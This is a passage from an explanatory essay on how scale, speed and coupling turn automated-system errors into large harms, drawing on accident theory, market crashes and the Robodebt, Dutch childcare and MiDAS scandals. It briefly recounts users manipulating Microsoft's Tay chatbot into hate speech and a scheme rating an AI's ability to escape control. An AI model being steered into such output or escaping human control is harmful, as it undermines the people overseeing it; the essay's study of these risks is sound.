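$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\sigma^2$$

The formula comes from adding the N variances and the N(N−1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and dividing by N². The first term comes from errors specific to each office, which cancel out more as N grows. The second comes from errors the offices share, and adding offices cannot reduce it because it doesn't contain N.

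| Correlation between offices | Typical average error, 100 offices | Typical average error, 10,000 offices | Typical weekly total for 1 million people in 100 offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1.00 | £0.10 | £1.0 million |
| 0.3 | £5.54 | £5.48 | £5.5 million |
| 1 | £10.00 | £10.00 | £10.0 million |

If the offices' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 offices to 10,000 barely changes how much their average error varies. Even with an unlimited number of offices, the average would vary about as much as it would with three or four independent ones.

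The formula describes totals, which may matter little to an individual. Someone who is £10 short gains nothing when a stranger gets £10 too much. Scale through a shared model has its largest effect on the worst case. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance that its scanning program will fail on a given day. The expected number of failures is ten a day whether the hospitals use separate programs or the same one. If the programs fail independently, more than 30 failures in one day would be extraordinarily rare. With a single shared fault, all 1,000 fail together on one day in 100, on average, and none fail on the other days.

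Shared errors also undermine backups. If two parts each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 uses. With a correlation of 0.3, they fail together about once in 330 uses. The space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal in case the first one failed. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) explain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the first seal's failure led the second to fail. Confidence in the backup had also helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

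Maas recommends that regulators encourage different AI designs for this reason. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, the computer scientist Dietterich (2018) similarly suggests combining diverse models so that one model's critical error matters less. Buying from two suppliers reduces the danger only if their models make different mistakes. Researchers have begun to measure how often language models make the same mistakes.

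The formula has no term for generality. If a narrow program has a monopoly, its users may all share all of its errors. But a narrow program usually links offices that do the same kind of work, whereas a general-purpose model could give hospitals, courts and banks the same fault on the same day. For a given number of users, generality could therefore make a shared failure harder to manage by spreading it across services that normally help one another.

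### Time to stop

The simplest model of speed multiplies the rate of loss by the time it takes people to respond:

$$L=r(t_n+t_i)$$

L is the total loss, r is the loss per unit of time, and the two times are how long people take to notice the problem and then to intervene. If a trading program loses £1 million a minute, and its owners take ten minutes to notice and five to halt it, they lose £15 million. Cutting the time to notice from ten minutes to two would reduce the loss to £7 million, whereas an off switch that worked instantly would reduce it only to £10 million.

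A slow system can do a great deal of damage if the response is even slower. A billing program that sends 500 false demands a week for two years sends about 52,000. Scale usually adds to the damage by raising r, since a system that makes more decisions can make more bad ones in the same time.

Coupling changes the calculation because the rate of loss, r, may grow as the failure spreads. If a fault begins in one machine and the number of affected machines doubles every five minutes, 64 are affected after half an hour and 4,096 after an hour. Responding after half an hour instead of an hour therefore prevents more than 98% of the damage, compared with half if r were constant. Speed and coupling together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

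The model assumes that stopping is safe. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor may abort a landing, and Leveson and colleagues point out that this works because there is usually little other traffic. But at busy airports, pilots who aborted landings have come too close to planes taking off from crossing runways. Likewise, an operator could safely switch off a chatbot that writes jokes, but might cause a blackout by switching off a program that balances a power grid.

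In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) list four things that determine whether people can intervene in time: the delay before an output has an effect, how visible the system's state is, how attentive operators are and how easily they can correct a fault. They add that operators become less attentive and lose skill as automation increases. A system that rarely fails may therefore take longer to stop when it does fail.

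### Scoring a chatbot

Williams and Yampolskiy turned these ideas into a scoring scheme. One of their examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users manipulated it into producing hate speech, and Microsoft took it offline.

The assessor first chooses something the system controls, which for Tay was the creation of tweets. Tay's posts appeared within seconds. Williams and Yampolskiy gave tweet creation 1 out of 5 for observability and 2 out of 5 for correctability, assuming that staff were watching constantly but could not read every post.

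Next, the assessor estimates the maximum damage by imagining that a malicious person has taken control. For Tay, this was a loss of reputation. The assessor then rates coupling and the complexity of interactions, and looks up the risk of a system accident:

| Coupling | Linear | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

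Williams and Yampolskiy considered a social network both highly coupled and highly complex, so Tay's risk was "catastrophic".

A second table uses energy level and knowledge gap to estimate damage. The energy level is the physical energy available to the system. The knowledge gap is how far people's use of a technology exceeds their understanding of it. The letters stand for low, medium, high and catastrophic damage. The numbers show how far the harm could reach, from operators (1) through users and other staff (2) and bystanders (3) to future generations (4).

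| Energy level | Low knowledge gap | Medium knowledge gap | High knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | H3 | H3 | C4 |
| Medium | M3 | M3 | H4 |
| Low | L2 | L2 | M4 |

Tay used little energy, and its knowledge gap was medium because companies had deployed chatbots on that scale only a few times. The scheme rated its potential damage L2, meaning low damage to users and other staff, even though it rated its accident risk as catastrophic. The two ratings measure different things, but Williams and Yampolskiy describe Tay's damage potential as high in their recommendations, where they suggest that a person should have approved each tweet.

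The energy scale suits chemical plants better than software. Australia's debt formula used almost no energy and involved simple arithmetic, so it would get L2, the same level Williams and Yampolskiy give a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. An assessor could record the formula's harm under maximum damage, but such estimates can easily be wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy put the Roomba's maximum damage at about $200, and later learned that a similar robot had got so tangled in a sleeping person's hair that paramedics had to help.

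They do not think accident theory covers everything, so a separate part of their scheme rates the AI itself from 0 to 3 for autonomy, goal complexity, ability to escape and resemblance to a human. They reserve the top level for AGI or humans, and recommend keeping any system that might reach it disconnected from networks. The scheme applies Perrow's dimensions to existing systems but still treats AGI as a special danger.

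### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations have run hazardous technology for decades with very few accidents. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and power grids, and called them high-reliability organisations. Their staff look for small signs of trouble, practise for surprises and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. An organisation can therefore answer Perrow's dilemma about management by centralising its goals and training while leaving urgent decisions to people on the spot.

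Leveson and colleagues reply that most of these systems were never tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because engineers designed slack into it. They divided the sky into sectors, limited how one sector affects another, and kept planes far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Researchers observed the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather. These examples are therefore good evidence that loose coupling works, but they do little to show that good management can replace it.

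Another problem is that the researchers chose organisations with good safety records and described what they did, without comparing them with organisations that had accidents. The researchers therefore could not tell which practices mattered. Perrow cites a study by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found high-reliability theory less convincing.

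Even if the practices work, AI companies may struggle to copy them. The organisations in the original studies understood their technology almost completely and changed it slowly. Air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for about 30 years when Leveson and colleagues wrote about it. AI developers release new models within months of each other and often discover what the models can do after release.

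Big internet platforms are a better precedent, since their software changes constantly and still rarely goes down. Kroll and colleagues attribute this to site reliability engineering, in which managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept and delay new features when a service exceeds the limit. They also point out that the method accepts some failure. That is sensible for a website that might be down for an hour, but not for a system whose first serious failure could kill people.

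Dietterich argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events, where it found 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thinks officers at an event could manage this by checking each alarm carefully. An officer with the same technology in a body camera would have no time to check when facing someone who might be armed.

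### Measuring coupling before the accident

Perrow admitted a "possible circularity" in his scheme, because he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they had accidents. If air traffic control had few accidents, it was tempting to conclude that its coupling must be loose and then look for evidence. He said that people would have to test the scheme on systems he had not used to create it.

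Perrow's record of predictions is mixed. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years, and Chernobyl exploded in 1986, but he later decided that it was not a normal accident. In a later edition of *Normal Accidents*, he called the Y2K computer problem the "quintessential" normal accident of the time. Many programs stored years as two digits and might misread 2000 as 1900. The new year passed without a major disaster, but programmers had spent years fixing the fault, so this is little evidence of what would have happened without their work.

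Engineers can reduce the circularity by measuring designs directly. They can measure how long a fault takes to reach the next component, or how long a hospital could keep operating without its scheduling software. Some technology companies deliberately cause failures in working systems to see what happens, a practice called chaos engineering. Such tests make the time to stop easier to estimate than coupling in general. Williams and Yampolskiy use only three levels of coupling because they think finer distinctions would be arbitrary.

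A measurement can also become outdated. Staff gradually depart from written procedures to save time, which may leave a system less tightly coordinated than its designers intended. If an emergency suddenly requires close coordination again, staff may not be ready for it. An assessor who looked only at the original design would miss this change.

Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable also needs a time scale. A plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year will almost certainly have one eventually, but its chance of having one in 40 years is only 0.4%. Williams and Yampolskiy cite the management scholar Samir Shrivastava and colleagues, who argue that inevitability makes no practical difference if the expected wait for an accident is much longer than the system's life.

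Calling an accident "inevitable" has practical meaning only when enough systems are in use. With 400 independent plants of that kind, the chance of at least one accident in 40 years is about 80%. Similarly, a fault too rare to matter to the owner of one copy of a program may be close to certain to occur in at least one of a million copies.

### Leveson's alternative

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues accept that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely. They mainly criticize Perrow for ignoring hazard, so that his categories describe how likely an accident is but not what kind. Perrow attributed the safety of bakeries to their linear processes. Leveson and her colleagues reply that even a very complicated bakery would be safe from large explosions, because it contains nothing that could cause one. As with the chess engine, comparisons make sense only between systems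 with similar hazards.

They also argue that accident rates do not match Perrow's chart. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in the dangerous quadrant, but no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. Mining is low on the chart but has a terrible accident record. They also count chemical plants as an example of dangerous manufacturing, which is unfair to Perrow, who charted them separately and considered them complex.

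Perrow can reply that miners mostly die from simple component failures, which he always said were far more common than the system accidents his theory predicts. This reply protects the theory but makes it less useful for ranking, because a system that never has a system accident can still kill more people than one that does.

Catastrophe also depends on conditions outside the system, so a record without catastrophes may partly reflect luck. After gas from a chemical plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was as deadly, because the wind, the time of day or the number of people nearby happened to be different.

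Leveson's own method, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts write down the conditions that must always hold, such as the power being off whenever an access door is open. They identify who or what enforces each condition, from software to managers and regulators, and check whether each of these enforcers has accurate information about the system. Finally, they look for pressures that could weaken the controls over time. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adapts this tradition into seven lessons for AI.

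The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows why the method does not begin by looking for a broken part. When the spacecraft extended its legs during descent, they produced brief false signals, as engineers expected. The software treated these signals as a landing and switched off the engines too early, although the legs, engines and software all met their specifications. The program had an extremely narrow job, but it controlled the engines directly, and nobody had time to correct it.

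Leveson and colleagues particularly object to giving a whole industry one score, since two nuclear plants can have very different designs. The same objection applies to giving all general-purpose AI systems, or all narrow ones, one risk level. STAMP avoids this by examining each system in its setting, which takes time and expert knowledge. A regulator responsible for thousands of systems would still need a quick way to decide which to examine first. It could start by asking roughly what each system controls, how many places share its errors, and how long it would take someone to stop it.

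## Investigations of automated market crashes

Financial markets are an unusually good place to study those questions. Exchanges record the time of every trade, and regulators can compel firms to hand over internal records, so investigators can often work out how long a failure lasted and what ended it. The direct harm from a bad trade is lost money, so the hazard is also roughly the same in each case. The programs in the best-documented failures were all narrow.

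### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within 40 minutes. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report that September. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report's timeline at length in *The Flash Crash* and examine E-mini trading in more detail.

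At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Prices were already volatile that day, and fewer traders than usual were offering to buy.

High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first. Their software buys and sells within fractions of a second and rarely holds anything for long. They then tried to resell the contracts, often to each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The investigators called this a "hot potato" effect.

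The extra trading made the fund's program sell faster. If traders pass the same 1,000 contracts around ten times in a minute, the recorded volume is 10,000, and a program set to sell 9% of volume sells another 900, even if no new buyers have appeared.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

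The fall had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Some traders bought the E-mini as it became cheap and sold the matching shares or funds, which pushed those prices down too. Many small investors had also left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level, and there were few buyers for these orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started.

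The joint report compares the 6 May sale with another, at least as large, that the same fund company had made within the previous year. In the earlier sale, the company used manual trading and several programs that considered price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold that many in about 20 minutes. The comparison is good evidence that speed mattered, although market conditions on the two days also differed.

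### Ordinary behaviour under unusual pressure

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They measured how these accounts' holdings moved with the price, second by second, on the three days before the crash, and tested whether the pattern changed on the day of the crash.

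There was little evidence that the high-frequency traders changed their trading pattern while prices were falling. The slower intermediaries, called market makers, did change theirs. On none of the four days studied did the high-frequency traders together hold more than about 4,000 contracts, or the market makers more than 1,500. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, over five times what the two groups of intermediaries were willing to hold.

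Software can therefore help cause a crash while behaving as it normally does. A regulator watching those 16 accounts on an ordinary afternoon would have seen much the same behaviour and might have concluded that it was harmless. The danger came from a sale much larger than the traders could absorb. Just before the pause, as prices fell further, the high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had recently bought.

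The study's data cover only completed trades, so it could miss traders who withdrew their offers to buy. It is also not an independent check on the joint report, because the investigators based part of their account on an early version of the same research.

### Disputes about the cause

Many people in the industry rejected the official explanation. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, several market participants denied that the fund's sale had caused the crash. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, also contested the report, according to Fortune (2016). The data firm Nanex argued that the fund had only waited for buyers and had never placed orders that would trade immediately. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite research by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen that found half of the fund's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

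In 2015, police in London arrested Navinder Sarao, a British trader. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders the trader intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. The CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014, including the day of the crash. He also admitted making at least $12.8 million from the scheme, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*.

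Sarao's admission does not establish that he caused the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to it. He also manipulated the market on other days, and no comparable crash followed.

The rival explanations are compatible. The fund had sold just as many contracts before, the high-frequency traders behaved much as usual, and Sarao spoofed on many other days. None of these had caused a collapse by itself. A regulator looking for a single program that caused the crash might have found none that looked dangerous in isolation, as Perrow's theory of accidents would predict.

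### What the trading pause did

The pause was automatic. The exchange's software checked for chains of stop orders that would move the E-mini by more than six index points, roughly half a percent at the time. When it found one, it stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading then restarted with an auction like the one that opens each day. This gave buyers a chance to return before the next trade set a new price.

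The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped, since prices stopped falling when the pause began. The fund's program also kept selling until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were rising, so the size of the sale alone cannot explain the fall. But this was a single event, and prices might have been close to their lowest point anyway.

The pause also covered only the E-mini. Many shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover, because the futures exchange could not stop trading in them. Safeguards are broader today, and CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* explains that the exchange coordinates some of its pauses with the share markets. Overnight, trading in an American share-index future stops for two minutes if its price moves more than 3.5% within an hour.

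### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), its trouble began with a function called Power Peg, which it stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares bought or sold to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and never checked whether Power Peg still worked.

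In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for completed orders no longer worked.

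The fault lasted about 45 minutes, during which 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million.

Knight's staff noticed the problem long before they stopped it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position was coming from.

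Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code, which they suspected was at fault, from the seven servers where it was working. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, so all eight failed in the same way. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so the engineers tried to diagnose the fault while the system continued to trade. Disconnecting it first would have limited the loss even if they had never found the cause.

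The damage outside Knight was smaller. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some other traders got worse prices as a result, and some got better ones. Other traders gained much of what Knight lost, and no wider crash followed. Knight merged with another trading firm within a year.

Knight also agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule on access to markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court tested them. The order details the technical sequence, but enforcement orders concentrate on what the firm did wrong. It cannot show how many other brokers had old code on their servers and avoided a similar failure by luck.

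### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London trading subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one box for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the second. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

Several unrelated problems hid the mistake. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that an outside price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1. The form therefore displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. It was a bank holiday, and the team that normally monitored such orders had handed its duties to another desk because staff were on leave.

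The system produced 711 warnings in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader could dismiss all the warnings except absolute blocks without scrolling down, and did so. A final window showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Citigroup's system required a person's approval twice, but it made approval so easy that the error got through both times.

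Automatic limits worked better:

| Stage | Orders still active | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Order as typed | 349 | $444 billion |
| After absolute limits in the order system | 291 | $196 billion |
| After entry checks in the trading system | 284 | $189 billion |
| After automatic suspensions during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | – | $1.4 billion |

About 0.3% of Citigroup's mistaken order reached the market. The trading program was set to spread its sales over the rest of the day, which gave people time to react. The trader noticed an odd figure in a separate risk system after about ten minutes and cancelled the order three and a half minutes later. Citigroup lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss, although its trader's order was far larger than the positions Knight's software accumulated.

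An index of European shares fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of Citigroup's first sales. The FCA says only that the error "coincided" with the fall, which soon reversed. Investigators would need to know what other traders did in those minutes to measure how much of the fall Citigroup caused.

A simple limit on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. In London, a different safeguard suspended trading in any share whose price had moved by 15% since the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. A monitoring team sent a warning email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

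The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large British financial firms, adds in its *Final Notice* (2024) that it had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. The two regulators together fined the firm about £62 million. People inside and outside the organisation already knew about the weakness, as in many of the disasters that Kroll and colleagues describe.

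### How often fast markets fail

Regulators investigate the days when something goes wrong, so their findings are much better evidence of how losses grow than of how likely a fast, tightly coupled market is to crash. The E-mini traded at high speed on thousands of other days without a crash like the one on 6 May.

In 2013 the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues identified 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in American share prices between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. They counted cases in which a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within a second and a half. They suggested that groups of competing programs were interacting too quickly for people to intervene. They also noted that the events became more frequent around the start of the 2008 financial crisis, though this correlation does not show that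 one caused the other.

Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon examined similar events in the four most volatile months of roughly the same period, and blamed the market's rules. They found that many involved intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader accept worse and worse prices on one exchange without that exchange first checking for better prices elsewhere. If they are right, a single large order can cause such an event without any interaction between competing programs. Tiny crashes were routine and almost never spread, whichever explanation is correct.

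Bitcoin gives a rough idea of how often larger crashes happen. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) searched trading in one Bitcoin futures contract from June 2020 to December 2024 for falls of more than 3% within five minutes. They found 66, of which 43 met their test for a substantial recovery. About 96% of days had no such fall, even though the market is volatile and highly automated.

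Borrowing makes these markets more tightly coupled. Suppose a trader puts up $10,000 and borrows $90,000 to buy $100,000 of Bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the trader's own money, so the exchange's software sells the Bitcoin before the price drops that far. The sale pushes the price down, which can cause the software to sell other traders' holdings.

A very large cascade of this kind took place on 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs of 100% on Chinese goods. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced closures within a day. That figure is the size of the positions, not the amount people lost, and CoinGlass warned that it was probably too low because exchanges had not reported all closures. The tariff news would have lowered prices even without automation, so the total cannot be used to work out how much of the fall came from forced selling.

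Speed and coupling are therefore good predictors of how much an error will cost once it starts, though they are little help in predicting which day a market will crash. We cannot tell from these cases whether general-purpose systems would have done better or worse, because firms had hardly begun to use them for trading when the main failures occurred. Among the narrow programs, though, the broader one was not always more dangerous. The program that sold the fund's contracts in 20 minutes was, if anything, narrower than the ones that had taken five hours, because it ignored the price.

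## Inquiries into mass wrongful decisions by government systems

Inquiries, audits and court cases have documented in detail three government systems that wrongly accused large numbers of people of owing money or committing fraud. The systems, in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan, were all narrow. A government may take years to stop a faulty program that takes money from other people, whereas a trading firm has a strong reason to quickly stop one that is losing the firm's own money.

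### Robodebt

Critics called the Australian scheme that used the debt formula Robodebt. Australia calculates welfare benefits from what a person earned in each fortnight, but employers report earnings to the tax office as a yearly total. The Department of Human Services compared the two sets of records and, from 2016, asked people to go online to explain any difference. If someone didn't reply or couldn't fill every gap, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the employment period the employer had reported.

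Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job. The person claims benefits only in the second half and correctly reports no income. The employer's record shows A$26,000 and wrongly lists the job as lasting the whole year. Averaging therefore assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 with no income.

In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The person was entitled to the full A$500 each fortnight and owes nothing. But the software uses earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the entitlement to A$50, so it calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. A 10% penalty, which the department called a recovery fee, brings the demand to A$6,435.

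*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) is a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. It describes a student, Ms C, who had several casual jobs and whose pay varied. The system calculated that she owed A$4,386. She asked for a reassessment, but a debt collector demanded immediate payment before the department had finished it. A manual reassessment eventually reduced the debt to A$508. By then she had lost her job, which she attributed to the stress. The report also found that averaging had worked in some people's favour.

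Before Robodebt, the department found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, but staff could investigate only the 20,000 riskiest. They asked for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from employers. The guidelines allowed averaging only after staff had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income. Under Robodebt, the department stopped asking employers and made people find their own evidence, sometimes from five years earlier. It forecast 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, about 39 times the previous annual number. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) cites a Senate inquiry's finding that the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases staff had previously investigated in a year.

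The scheme claimed A$1.76 billion from about 526,000 people through some 794,000 debts, according to SBS News' *$548.5 million*. That is about A$3,300 per person. The government later refunded or wrote off almost all of it, including A$746 million returned to about 381,000 people, because averaging could not prove that anyone owed the money. Some people may have received too much, so the total measures unlawful debts, not the exact amount overcharged.

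### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

In 2022 the government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* shows that officials had good evidence against averaging before the scheme began. In 2014 the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95% differed, though this figure does not show by how much. That same year, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which had expertise in welfare law, advised that such debts might not be consistent with the legislation.

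The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The Royal Commission found that one official had deliberately misled Cabinet. In a pilot later that year, about 60% of the people the department tried to contact did not respond. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes the inquiry's conclusion that if the same proportion failed to respond at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

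By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and the Ombudsman began to investigate. Officials in both departments deceived the investigators, and the Department of Social Services withheld its 2014 legal advice. Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. His office had examined whether the software followed its rules, but the rules were unlawful.

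Tribunals also struck down averaging in many individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. The department could lose one of these cases and still apply the formula to everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions, which would help other people find and use them.

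The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after people challenged their debts in court. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and acknowledged that several people had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money.

Compensation has taken even longer. A first settlement distributed about A$112 million in 2022. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and the victims' lawyers appealed. In September 2025 the government agreed to a new settlement of A$548.5 million, with A$475 million for compensation and the rest for costs. No court will now test the claim about what officials knew. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the Federal Court approved the agreement in June 2026. People who chose an individual assessment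 will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the government abandoned the method.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits to parents, adopted a system in 2013 to identify fraud. In *Code and Consequences*, the legal scholar Gilman (2026) compares it with Robodebt and Michigan's system. Part of the Dutch system used machine learning to predict which claims were risky. It associated low income and ethnic minority status with fraud, and its data included whether a parent had a second nationality.

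The model affected which families came under suspicion, but the law and the officials who applied it determined what happened to them. Until late 2019, officials and courts interpreted the law as requiring families to repay the whole benefit even for quite small faults. A family that received €10,000 towards an €11,000 childcare bill, but could prove that it paid only €500 of the remaining €1,000, would have owed the full €10,000. A proportional rule would have reclaimed roughly €500.

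Officials made this worse by expecting parents to prove their innocence without telling them why they were under suspicion or which evidence was missing. Gilman cites research showing that the government could not provide evidence of wrongful intent in 94% of cases. Officials also misled parliament about how the system worked. When investigators suspected a childcare agency, they stopped payments to whole groups of parents, so some families got into trouble without a high risk score.

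If the tax authority had chosen families at random, it would have spread suspicion more fairly, but the strict rule would still have ruined many of those it caught. A proportional rule would have made most of the debts much smaller, but the authority would have continued to discriminate if it had kept the model. People of foreign descent were about 3.5 times as likely as others to be identified for fraud, though that figure does not separate the effect of the model's scores from that of officials' choices.

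The Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal in January 2021. More than 1,600 children from affected families went into foster care. Gilman puts the number of accused parents at up to 30,000. NL Times reports that the government had recognised almost 38,000 people as affected by October 2024. But in June 2026, sources claimed that some 20,000 parents had received compensation by mistake, so the number of victims is still uncertain.

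### Michigan's MiDAS

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. Like Robodebt, MiDAS compared records from different sources, and it made a similar mistake. It spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over every week, including weeks when the person had no work.

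Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses the job, and correctly reports no earnings for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Averaged over the whole quarter, the earnings are about $460 a week, so all seven honest reports look false. If the person received $300 a week in benefits for those seven weeks, the total is $2,100. The agency demanded up to four times the original benefits, here $8,400, plus interest.

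MiDAS posted questions to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. It searched records from the previous six years, so many of these people had stopped claiming and had no reason to log in. The agency did not email, write or phone to tell them about the questions. If they did not reply, or answered "yes" to one of the questions, MiDAS automatically recorded fraud. Most people learned of this only after the 30-day appeal deadline had passed, and the agency left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered.

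Between October 2013 and August 2015 the agency accused more than 40,000 people of fraud. A state review of over 22,000 of these cases found that 93% did not involve fraud, so more than 20,000 of the reviewed accusations were false. The rate may have been different in the remaining cases. Some of the people the review cleared may also have been overpaid through an honest mistake, since MiDAS did not distinguish mistakes from fraud.

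The agency seized tax refunds and took money from people's wages. Estimates of how many of the accused declared bankruptcy range from over 1,000 to over 11,000. The state halted the automated findings in 2015 under pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit and the press. Two years later it refunded $20.8 million and passed a law requiring a person to take part in fraud decisions.

### Shared properties and slow correction

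| | Robodebt | Dutch system | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Fixed averaging rule | Risk scores, partly from machine learning | Fixed rules, including averaging |
| People accused or charged | About 526,000 | 30,000 to 38,000 | More than 40,000 |
| What the software produced | Debts | Suspicion | Findings of fraud |
| Cost of an error to the person | The false debt, often plus 10% | Often the whole benefit | Up to four times the benefit, plus interest |

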